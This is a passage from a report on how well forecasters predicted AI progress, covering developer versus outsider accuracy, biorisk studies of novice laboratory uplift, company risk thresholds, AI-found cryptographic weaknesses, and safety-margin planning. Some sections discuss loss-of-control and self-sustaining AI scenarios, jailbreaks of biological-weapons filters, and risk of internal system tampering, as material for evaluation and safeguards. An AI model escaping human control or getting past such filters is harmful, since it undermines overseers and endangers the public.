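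### Early knowledge or better judgement

A developer can be right because she has already seen the result. The person who sat out the MMLU question in Steinhardt's contest had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. If he had answered, he would easily have beaten Hypermind's other forecasters without any forecasting skill. Employees usually have a duty to keep such results secret, so conscientious insiders stay out of contests on the questions they know most about. This makes insiders as a group look less well informed than they are.

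The AI Digest survey gives a rough measure of how much early knowledge helps forecasters. OpenAI announced o3 halfway through the survey, giving later respondents information that some of its staff already had. Kokotajlo's two ranks imply that 33 of the 275 people who answered after the announcement (12%) finished in the top 41, compared with 8 of the 138 who answered before it (6%). The two groups may also have differed in other ways.

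Partial knowledge could also mislead forecasters. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 71.7% of SWE-bench Verified, and the survey's organisers added this figure to the information they gave respondents. Binksmith and colleagues later explained that o3 had five attempts at each problem, so the score didn't count under the survey's rules. The median forecast for that benchmark was too high. Someone who had worked on the test at OpenAI would have known how the company got the score.

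Comparing forecasts over different periods can help show whether any advantage developers have comes from inside knowledge or better judgement. An advantage from seeing unreleased models should be large for questions that resolve within a few months and mostly gone for questions two or three years ahead, while better judgement should help over both periods. An organiser could also show developers and outsiders the same unreleased results, under a confidentiality agreement, and see whether the developers still did better.

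Forecasting well doesn't seem to require inside access to an AI developer. Cotra came third in the survey with forecasts she registered a week before o3's announcement, and Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* before he joined OpenAI.

### Control over the outcome

Developers can also be right because they help bring about what they predict. In July 2025, traders on a prediction market lowered their estimate of the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold from about 50% to about 26% in roughly a week, because they had heard no news of anyone trying. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that a team of three at OpenAI had spent two months working towards it. The team members knew about the attempt and could make it more likely to succeed.

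AI companies sometimes decide the outcomes that forecasters are trying to predict. In the AI Digest survey, respondents predicted whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its own models in four areas, including persuasion. OpenAI assigned these levels itself, and in April 2025 it removed persuasion from its risk framework, which left that question without an answer. Employees involved in such decisions could predict them well without knowing more than outsiders about the future of AI.

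A fairer test would be to have developers predict how a rival's next model will score on a benchmark run by an outside organisation. The little evidence there is suggests that their advantage would shrink. In December 2024, Pichai had access to Google's unreleased work as head of the company, yet he predicted that progress would get harder. OpenAI announced o3 that same month.

### Which predictions people remember

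Suppose that 20 executives each make a different bold prediction, and each prediction has an independent 10% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

and whoever made it will look farsighted. People will quote that prediction for years and forget most of the others. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss raises a similar problem, because the company published it only after it had succeeded.

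To remove this effect, a grader has to choose the predictions before knowing how they turn out. For example, she could list every dated prediction that the heads of the leading companies made in a three-month period, and later grade all of them. She should choose outsiders' predictions the same way. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast is well known partly because so much of it came true, and many less accurate forecasts from that year have been forgotten.

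### Why developers may look worse than they are

Company leaders' public predictions can serve aims other than accuracy. A company raising money benefits if investors think powerful AI is close, and an executive who wants governments to prepare has a reason to stress the earliest plausible date. Anthropic made its prediction about powerful AI in advice to the White House.

Developers also have incentives to understate their progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that companies may not want to reveal how much of their research AI has automated, because of competition and concerns about regulation or their reputation. It recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Not being employed by a developer isn't quite enough, since an outsider such as Vollmer can still have a financial interest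 in one.

A grader could test for the effect of these incentives by comparing leaders' public statements with their own staff's forecasts when the staff are paid for accuracy. LEAP comes close to allowing this comparison. Murphy and colleagues report that leaders of the top companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than 20 years. In the panel's first three surveys, its industry members gave much the same forecasts as everyone else. Leaders may be exaggerating, or they may know things that most of the industry doesn't, but LEAP has too few members from the leading companies to determine which.

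Readers can also mistake a forecaster's most likely date (the mode) for the median, as many did with *AI 2027*. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog described widely circulated graphs that showed a line labelled "Daniel's Mode" next to one labelled "Eli's Median". Anyone who reads both lines as medians will conclude too early that Daniel Kokotajlo was wrong.

The biggest obstacle to grading developers is the lack of stated probabilities, though these take little effort to supply. When the longest published time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a dozen METR employees answered an informal poll about how long it would be at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. Anyone can score these forecasts in January 2027 if METR has published a usable measurement by then. A similar poll of employees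 at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, published with its date, would provide better evidence of developers' calibration than another year of interviews.

### Leaning the right way and still being overconfident

A group can be right to expect fast progress and still be badly calibrated. Suppose Ada, who works for a developer, and Ben, who doesn't, each predict next year's best score on five benchmarks. The existing trend points to about 50% on each. Progress turns out to be fast, with scores of 59%, 62%, 66%, 70% and 77%.

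| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast for each benchmark | 68% | 52% |
| 80% range | 65% to 71% | 32% to 72% |
| Average bias, in points | +1.2 | −14.8 |
| Results inside the range | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average log score (lower is better) | 5.5 | 4.2 |

The log scores treat each forecast as a bell curve. Ada correctly expected fast progress, and her median was far closer to the results than Ben's, but she scored worse because she was much too confident. With the same median and a range from 58% to 78%, her forecast would have covered all five results and scored 3.3, better than either original forecast. Ben's ranges contained the right share of results even though he expected far too little progress. Five results from one year are too few to show that he is well calibrated, and his low median would have looked like good judgment if progress had been slow.

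Company leaders seldom give ranges with their predictions, so we can at most estimate their bias and can't check whether they are overconfident. Epoch AI checked this for the outsiders in the AI Digest survey and found that an average of 77% of their 80% ranges contained the result across the five benchmarks, AI revenue and public concern. That is good calibration for a single year, and no AI company has a comparable figure.

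### How far to trust developers

There is a good argument for giving developers' forecasts more weight than outsiders', because developers see models months before anyone else and know which projects their companies are paying for. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, which no outsider had the data to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that leading companies are best placed to measure how much AI is automating their research, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. When company leaders have been wrong about timing, they have mostly predicted events too early. Where the predicted event has since happened, they were off by a smaller factor than the surveyed researchers, whose predictions were too late.

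However, much of this could also be true of people with no special skill. Progress in 2025 and 2026 was unusually fast, so anyone who always expects fast progress would look accurate in those years. Outsiders such as Cotra have also forecast well from public information, and they gave probabilities that made their mistakes easy to see. Developers' early knowledge is mostly about their own models, while a jump in the state of the art can come from any company.

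Company leaders almost never gave probabilities, so there is no way to tell whether they were better calibrated than outsiders. Since 2024, the leaders have tended to expect too much too soon, while most outsiders have tended to underestimate progress by a wider margin. A developer's forecast deserves extra weight when it is about what her own company's models will be able to do within the next few months. There is no good evidence that she will do better than an outsider with a strong forecasting record when predicting a competitor's models or anything several years away.

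## Forecasts of biological, cyber and autonomy risks

By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most forecasters had not expected this until after 2030. That summer, researchers gave o3 and other leading models to people with little or no laboratory experience, who did no better at a series of laboratory tasks than people with only the internet. Forecasters had expected the models to help more than they did.

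### The virology test

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again supposing AI had each of 13 hypothetical abilities. The median expert gave 0.3% at first, and 1.5% if an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. That test has expert-written questions that require picking every correct answer from a list. The generalists gave similar estimates to the experts.

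Most experts expected the 13 abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that o3 already had one of these abilities, matching the top team. Models could probably also answer long written questions about biological threats well, which was another of the 13.

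The experts' answers imply how unlikely they thought this was. The 1.5% assumed that a test in early 2026 would show AI matching the virologists. If $p$ is the chance of that, and $r$ is the risk of an epidemic otherwise, then

$$0.3\%=p\times 1.5\%+(1-p)\times r$$

Since $r$ can't be negative, $p$ can't be more than 20%. If $r$ was 0.2%, $p$ was about 8%. This calculation treats medians from many people as one person's answers, so it is only a rough guide.

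The risk estimates themselves are almost impossible to grade, because if the risk were 1.5% every year, there would still be an even chance of going 46 years without such an epidemic. Graders can check only the intermediate steps, such as what AI can do and how much it helps people.

Respondents also considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% in that case, and at 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted two kinds of safeguard. One was to keep the leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The other was to legally require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

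### The novice trial

The experts thus considered a top score on a written test about as dangerous as half of non-experts being able to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how much these two outcomes differ.

Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. About half, chosen at random, could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did five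 of the 76 without it.

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The medians were:

| Group | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
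| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The superforecasters came closest, but their forecast for the group with AI was still clearly too high. If each person in that group had a 16% chance of success, the chance of four or fewer successes would be about 0.4%.

The virologists look worst in the table because they greatly overestimated novices in general. They predicted the smallest proportional benefit from AI, a gain of a third, while the superforecasters predicted a doubling. The trial's ratio of novices' performance with AI to their performance without it was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), which doesn't rule out either prediction. The trial therefore doesn't show that superforecasters understand AI's benefit to novices better than virologists do.

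### Why the test and the trial disagree

Because so few people succeeded, the trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Among people who attended almost every session, 80% of those with AI learned to keep cells alive to the required standard, compared with 63% of those without it. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than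 the main result.

The test also measures something different from the trial, because its questions contain the technical terms and details that an expert would supply. A novice has to work out what to ask and recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than a written description. Heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users.

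Novices gain much more from AI when all the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On long written questions about virology, however, people with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that chance could explain.

Participants in the trial could use o3, among other models, so the same model can match virologists on a test and make little difference to a novice in a laboratory. The trial doesn't show what later models can do, or how much a person with some training would gain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, but they also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

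The trial changed forecasters' views of the overall risk only slightly. For 2028, their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or \$1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues first surveyed these forecasters, o3 had already met the condition that the earlier experts had associated with a 1.5% risk, yet the new group's median was only 0.3%. They were different people, and some may not have known about o3's result. They may also have concluded that the test mattered less than the earlier experts had thought.

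After seeing the trial's result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. For 2026, half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5%. Their forecasts agree closely even though the trial's result depends on four people. A repeat of the trial with current models could soon show that the forecasts were wrong.

### Risk levels that OpenAI sets itself

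The AI Digest survey's questions about danger depended on OpenAI's ratings of its own models' risk as low, medium, high or critical.

| Event by the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity reaches medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy reaches medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk reaches high | 30% | Ruled yes | 0.49 |
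| Persuasion reaches high | 40% | None, because OpenAI removed the category | |

The average Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. The questions about cybersecurity and autonomy had resolved "yes" by 25 February 2025, five weeks after the survey closed. That day OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gave medium risk ratings in both areas to deep research, a web-browsing system built on an early version of o3.

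The 30% forecast is harder to grade because in April OpenAI replaced its framework with one that tracks only biological and chemical risks in this area. In May Binksmith and colleagues, who ran the survey, expected to rule the question ambiguous. On 17 July OpenAI decided to treat a new product, ChatGPT agent, as high-risk under the new rules, and the organisers eventually ruled the answer a yes. That ruling accounts for most of the forecasters' poor result. Without the question, their average Brier score would have been 0.14, which is fairly good.

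OpenAI also wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the high level as a precaution. It later did the same for GPT-5, again without definitive evidence. The survey question was about what OpenAI would report, so "yes" is a reasonable ruling, but it doesn't establish that the models had the dangerous ability.

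A forecast of this kind combines a prediction about a model with a prediction about a company. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a model will have the ability. She thinks the company would declare the high level 90% of the time if it did, and 15% of the time as a precaution if it didn't. Her forecast for the declaration is

$$0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.15=0.30$$

If the company then declares the high level, her estimate of the chance that the model really has the ability should rise to 0.18/0.30, or 60%. But if she had thought the company would take the precaution half the time, she would have forecast 58%, and the declaration would raise her estimate to only 31%. Readers cannot tell from the survey how much of a respondent's 30% came from expecting the ability and how much from expecting a precaution.

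Epoch AI found that many respondents doubted models would enable an expert to create a truly new threat, and thinks they were right. They also doubted that models would meaningfully help non-experts, which Epoch AI thinks was wrong because GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard. It noted that superforecasters and biology experts had made the same mistake in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. However, those experts underestimated a test score. In the novice trial, which gave participants GPT-5 for the last two weeks, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. The evidence that respondents were wrong about non-experts therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's precaution and from written tests.

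Some respondents also expected OpenAI to understate its risk levels to avoid scrutiny. In biology, OpenAI instead raised the level before it had proof. A company's incentives can push a declaration in either direction, and the rules can change before the deadline. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), a copy of the biological question, shows a forecast of 40% from just nine people, so there isn't a larger crowd to compare with the survey.

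A better question would use a measurement that someone outside the company controls. For example, forecasters could predict whether a repeat of the novice trial will find that AI at least doubles the success rate. Predicting the company's declaration separately would still be useful because the declaration triggers safeguards.

### When developers expected to cross their own thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic both predicted in early 2025 that their models would soon reach a dangerous level of capability in biology, but neither gave a date or a probability.

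According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company noted at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that future models would soon be near or cross its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risk. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, make or use such weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because, although it had not determined that the model needed them, it could no longer rule this out.

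In its February report on deep research, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the high threshold "in the near future". In April it rated o3 below high in every category, although o3 could already match the virologists on the test. On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) repeated the forecast that upcoming models would reach the high level. ChatGPT agent followed 29 days later, less than five months after the February prediction.

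These were correct as forecasts of what the companies would do, and "near future" is a fair description of five months. They look much better than the survey's 30%, but the comparison is unequal because OpenAI wrote its prediction after the survey had closed, when it already had results from its own tests, and an OpenAI committee would decide whether the prediction came true.

It remains unproven whether Anthropic and OpenAI correctly forecast what their models could do for a novice. Participants in the novice trial had Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 near the end, both of which their developers had placed under stronger protections. The trial found no statistically significant benefit, but it could have missed one large enough to count as "meaningful" or "significant", terms that neither company defined numerically. Both companies had good reason to act before the evidence was complete,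 so their thresholds are more useful for deciding on safeguards than for grading forecasts.

### Hacking tests and the cryptography question

The AI Digest respondents' forecast for the hacking benchmark Cybench was 20 points too low, and a wrong starting figure explains only part of that error. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and found that some had argued only that the tasks were hard, without extending the existing trend.

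Anthropic disclosed its high score, though others had assumed that companies would keep such scores quiet. According to Planned Obsolescence, the record came from Anthropic's own version of the test, on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks. Anthropic had left out one of the original 40 tasks, but the model would have scored 80% even if it had failed that one.

OpenAI's internal hacking tests had shown fast progress by the spring of 2025. On the professional-level tasks, o1 scored 23%, o3 scored 58% and deep research scored 70%, Binksmith and colleagues reported that May. But deep research could browse the web, and OpenAI warned that models with web access may find published solutions to competition tasks instead of working them out.

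Competition tasks also have a more fundamental limit as a guide to danger, because someone has planted a weakness in each system and the organisers already know the solution. The most striking results of 2026 involved weaknesses that nobody had planted.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, but was not yet in use. The work took 60 hours and about \$100,000 of computing. PostQuantum.com reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

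On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record.

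The AI Digest survey for 2025 had no question about cryptography, and neither Cotra's detailed list of predictions for 2026 nor the topics that the AI Futures Project announced for the 2026 survey included it. Somebody may have recorded a forecast of AI breaking a cryptographic scheme, but these lists show what people who followed AI closely thought worth asking about.

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra listed five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about roughly four. One prediction was that AI wouldn't be able to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. That now looks wrong, given that most of OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results in October came from a single prompt. A question about cryptography asked in January would probably have drawn a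 low probability too.

Even a forecast that gave a low probability would have been useful. Organisations can take years to replace the cryptography in their systems, so a 5% chance of a serious weakness may justify finding out early which systems would need to change. Someone who has never considered the possibility acts as if the chance were zero, which risks the heaviest penalty under a scoring rule that penalises a missed event nine times as much as a false alarm.

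Forecasters also look better than they are because surveys don't ask about every event. Grades for the AI Digest survey cover only the outcomes its organisers chose, so an event that nobody listed adds nothing to the measured error. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking broader questions, such as whether AI will find a serious flaw in any security method that outside experts have reviewed for at least a year. They could also ask respondents to name a dangerous ability missing from the list and say how likely it is.

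The HAWK result would have settled the broader question within a day, because Anthropic described the attack and HAWK's designers accepted it. December's announcement would be harder to use, because the public can't check a weakness that the companies keep secret. A grader would have to rely on the companies' statement and the British agency's confirmation.

### Autonomy and loss of control

OpenAI's medium rating for autonomy reflected mostly programming skill. OpenAI raised deep research to that level because of its performance on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, although the model still did poorly on tests of realistic machine-learning research. The 65% forecast was therefore partly another forecast of a benchmark score.

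Some forecasts give probabilities for the dangerous outcomes themselves. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 2.5% chance that by the end of the year a set of AI systems could survive and keep growing without people, including by maintaining the machines they run on. She gave a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside any human authority and even a highly coordinated effort by the US military couldn't stop them.

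Neither has happened, and if neither happens by 31 December, the result will be very weak evidence of her calibration. Her 0.5% forecast for loss of control will get a Brier score of 0.000025, while someone who had forecast 5% would get 0.0025, which is also nearly perfect. As with epidemics, a grader would need far more than one year of results to tell which of the two was better calibrated.

Cotra's reasoning is easier to check than her probability. She thought the main route to losing control began with AI fully automating AI research around the middle of the year, after which AI would improve very rapidly. Judging by METR's November tests and Google's report on its own AI research, that automation didn't happen on schedule.

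METR (2025) surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about this chain of events. It asked them to assume that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast, with each year bringing as much progress as the three years up to GPT-5. Graders can score these answers only if AI meets the condition, and by then forecasters may have changed their minds about what the condition means, as the virology test showed.

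## Planning for dangerous capabilities when forecasts err

Suppose a government team needs working safeguards before AI agents can complete a dangerous project that would take a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours. A forecast puts that ability three years away. Most forecasts like this have predicted dates that were too late, by widely varying amounts, but the team still has to decide when to start work on the safeguards and how often to test new models.

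### Choosing what to measure

If the team waits until agents can complete the whole project, it will be too late to start building safeguards. It needs a precursor it can measure now, one that improves before the dangerous ability arrives. For a project with many steps, the success rate on single steps is a good candidate, since it rises long before whole projects succeed. The team then sets an action threshold well below the danger point and starts building the safeguards when the precursor's score reaches that threshold.

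Anthropic has used a precursor of this kind in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which let the company rule out that a model could automate AI research by showing that the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. This worked only while models failed at such tasks. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR later put at about 12 hours, could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But the company wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

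The two-to-eight-hour tasks gave an early warning but no further information after that. The team in the example would do better with tasks of 5, 20 and 80 hours, so that it can keep measuring progress most of the way to 160 hours. The precursor tasks also have to resemble the dangerous capability itself. OpenAI's o3 matched virologists on a written test, but novices who could use it did no better in the laboratory than novices who couldn't.

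### Correcting a forecast by past errors

The table compares how long five outcomes took with how long forecasters expected them to take. Where a forecaster gave a median score for a certain date, the table uses that date as the forecast for reaching the score.

| Forecast | Months expected | Months taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021: 31% on MATH | 34 | 10 | 0.3 |
| XPT experts, October 2022: Olympiad gold | about 92 | 33 | 0.4 |
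| Steinhardt, July 2022: 82% on MMLU | 11 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Pimpale's formula, February 2025: expert score on RE-Bench | 22 | at most 10 | at most 0.5 |
| Metaculus, February 2025: 66% on FrontierMath | 10 | 10 to 16 | 1.0 to 1.5 |

On a log scale the average ratio is about 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.57 in the natural log. If the next forecast is like these five, an 80% range for its ratio is

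$$0.53\times e^{\pm 1.53\times 0.57\times\sqrt{1+1/5}}\approx 0.2\text{ to }1.4$$

The 1.53 comes from Student's *t* distribution, which gives a wider range than a normal distribution because there are only five cases. A forecast of three years then becomes a central estimate of 19 months, with an 80% range from about 7 months to about four years.

The width of this range is more trustworthy than its centre, because capabilities that arrive early can be graded before those that arrive late. Olympiad gold and the RE-Bench score both came before their forecast dates, which have still not passed. The other three forecasts have an average ratio of about 0.63, which would move the central estimate to 23 months. The choice of forecasts matters even more. Replacing the Metaculus forecast with the AI researchers' date for solving an open mathematical problem, whose ratio was 0.06, would lower the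 average to 0.29.

### Testing intervals and safety margins

A model can pass the action threshold the day after a test, and the team won't know until the next one. If ability doubles every $d$ months and the team tests every $T$ months, ability can grow by a factor of $2^{T/d}$ between tests. METR's recent trend of about 10-fold growth a year means a doubling time of about 3.6 months, while the older trend's doubling time was close to seven months.

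| Time between tests | Growth if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.35 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, and the last row supports this warning.

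Finding out is only half of the delay, because the team then needs $L$ months to build the safeguards. It should also allow for measurement error with a factor $k$. The margin between the danger point and the action threshold is therefore

$$M=k\times 2^{(T+L)/d}$$

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a real value for $L$. On 19 February, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It was moderately confident of doing this by 1 January 2027, and met the goal on 6 October, about seven and a half months after setting it.

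If the team tests every three months, its margin must cover ten and a half months of growth, which is 7.5 times at the fast rate and 2.8 times at the slow one. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 suggests that a $k$ of about 2.3 would cover the true horizon nine times out of ten. Multiplying growth by $k$ gives a margin of about 17 at the fast rate and 6.5 at the slow one. The team should therefore act when the measured horizon reaches about 9 hours if it assumes the fast rate, or about 25 hours if it assumes the slow one. If the dangerous project resembles METR's tasks, a team that assumed the fast rate should have started work by March 2026.

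When safeguards are slow to build, testing more often helps less than building them faster. At the fast rate, monthly tests would raise the action threshold from 9 hours to about 14, while halving the time it takes to build the safeguards would raise it to about 19.

All of this assumes steady growth. Claude Mythos Preview alone doubled METR's record 80% time horizon, and one such jump would take almost four months off the team's warning time even at the fast rate. A jump like o3's on FrontierMath, where the odds of solving a problem rose about 15-fold, would leave no warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden change with scale among the limitations of its own assessment.

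Testing at fixed intervals doesn't protect against a jump within one training run. A developer can also test partly trained models, or scale up in smaller steps. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let the officer in charge limit further training of a model just below a threshold until the next safeguards were ready. An outside team has neither option, so it needs a larger margin or an agreement that developers will share early results.

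### Margins and forecasts in company policies

Anthropic's policies have relied less and less on fixed numbers. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists most of the changes.

| Version | Time between assessments | Margin below a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | three months | a sixfold buffer in scaling |
| 2.2 (2025) | six months, or fourfold growth in effective compute | no number; Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below |
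| 3.4 (2026) | risk report every three to six months | no number |

Effective compute measures the combined effect of bigger training runs and better methods. Fourfold growth means that a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute. A trigger based on this growth is reached sooner when progress speeds up, whereas a six-month deadline stays fixed. At the 9-fold annual growth that Anthropic uses as an illustration, effective compute quadruples in about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, it would quadruple in less than four months.

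The company lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six in 2024, after it found that the shorter interval led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. At the older doubling time of seven months, the change let ability grow 1.8-fold between tests instead of 1.35-fold, which was a reasonable trade for better tests. At the recent rate, ability grows 3.2-fold between tests instead of 1.8-fold.

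Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it didn't know how to calculate it. It wrote that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of the buffer, and that in one area it had relied on observation and rough guesses. It considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later. Version 2.2 still required informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round of testing. Version 3.4 has no such requirement, but Anthropic must publish an analysis outside the normal schedule when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also do so within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

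A forecast can still trigger Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company considers the threshold met if it observes *or expects* AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

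This is the right approach for a safeguard, because it takes effect before the ability arrives. Under version 3.4, it also requires outside experts to review any risk report on such models that Anthropic has heavily redacted. Nobody can grade it as a forecast, though, because it gives no date or probability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model rated High, and during development for a model rated Critical. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. It believes that Astra, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already warned that Astra might reach this level. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have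 to document safety before they continue any leading run of reinforcement learning, the source of o3's jump in capability.

OpenAI has also proposed that companies agree on shared limits and use perplexity to help judge when a model reaches one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of a model's average loss, so a loss of 1.74 gives a perplexity of 5.7. Developers can predict loss from much smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they could probably predict months ahead when a model will reach a perplexity limit. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it any better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. This is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other tests as well.

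The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring forecasts, as it calls for developers to estimate when they will have a model in the next risk tier. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the code and a Californian transparency law. Estimates under the code could give graders the dated developer forecasts they have lacked, if companies publish them with a range of dates and name the test that will decide the outcome.

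Companies also compare new models with earlier progress, mostly in words. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic described an unreleased successor to Claude Mythos 5 as a "noticeable improvement", though a smaller leap than Mythos Preview was. Planners need these comparisons in numbers. On METR's 80% time horizon, for example, Mythos Preview's advance over the previous record equaled nearly four months of progress on the fast trend, or more than seven on the slow one.

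### Results that would change forecasters' minds

A good precursor for testing is not always a good indicator for revising a forecast. The 2025 survey on faster AI progress by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute illustrates the difference. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They then estimated it again, assuming AI had achieved certain results.

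| Assumed result | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks | little change | little change |
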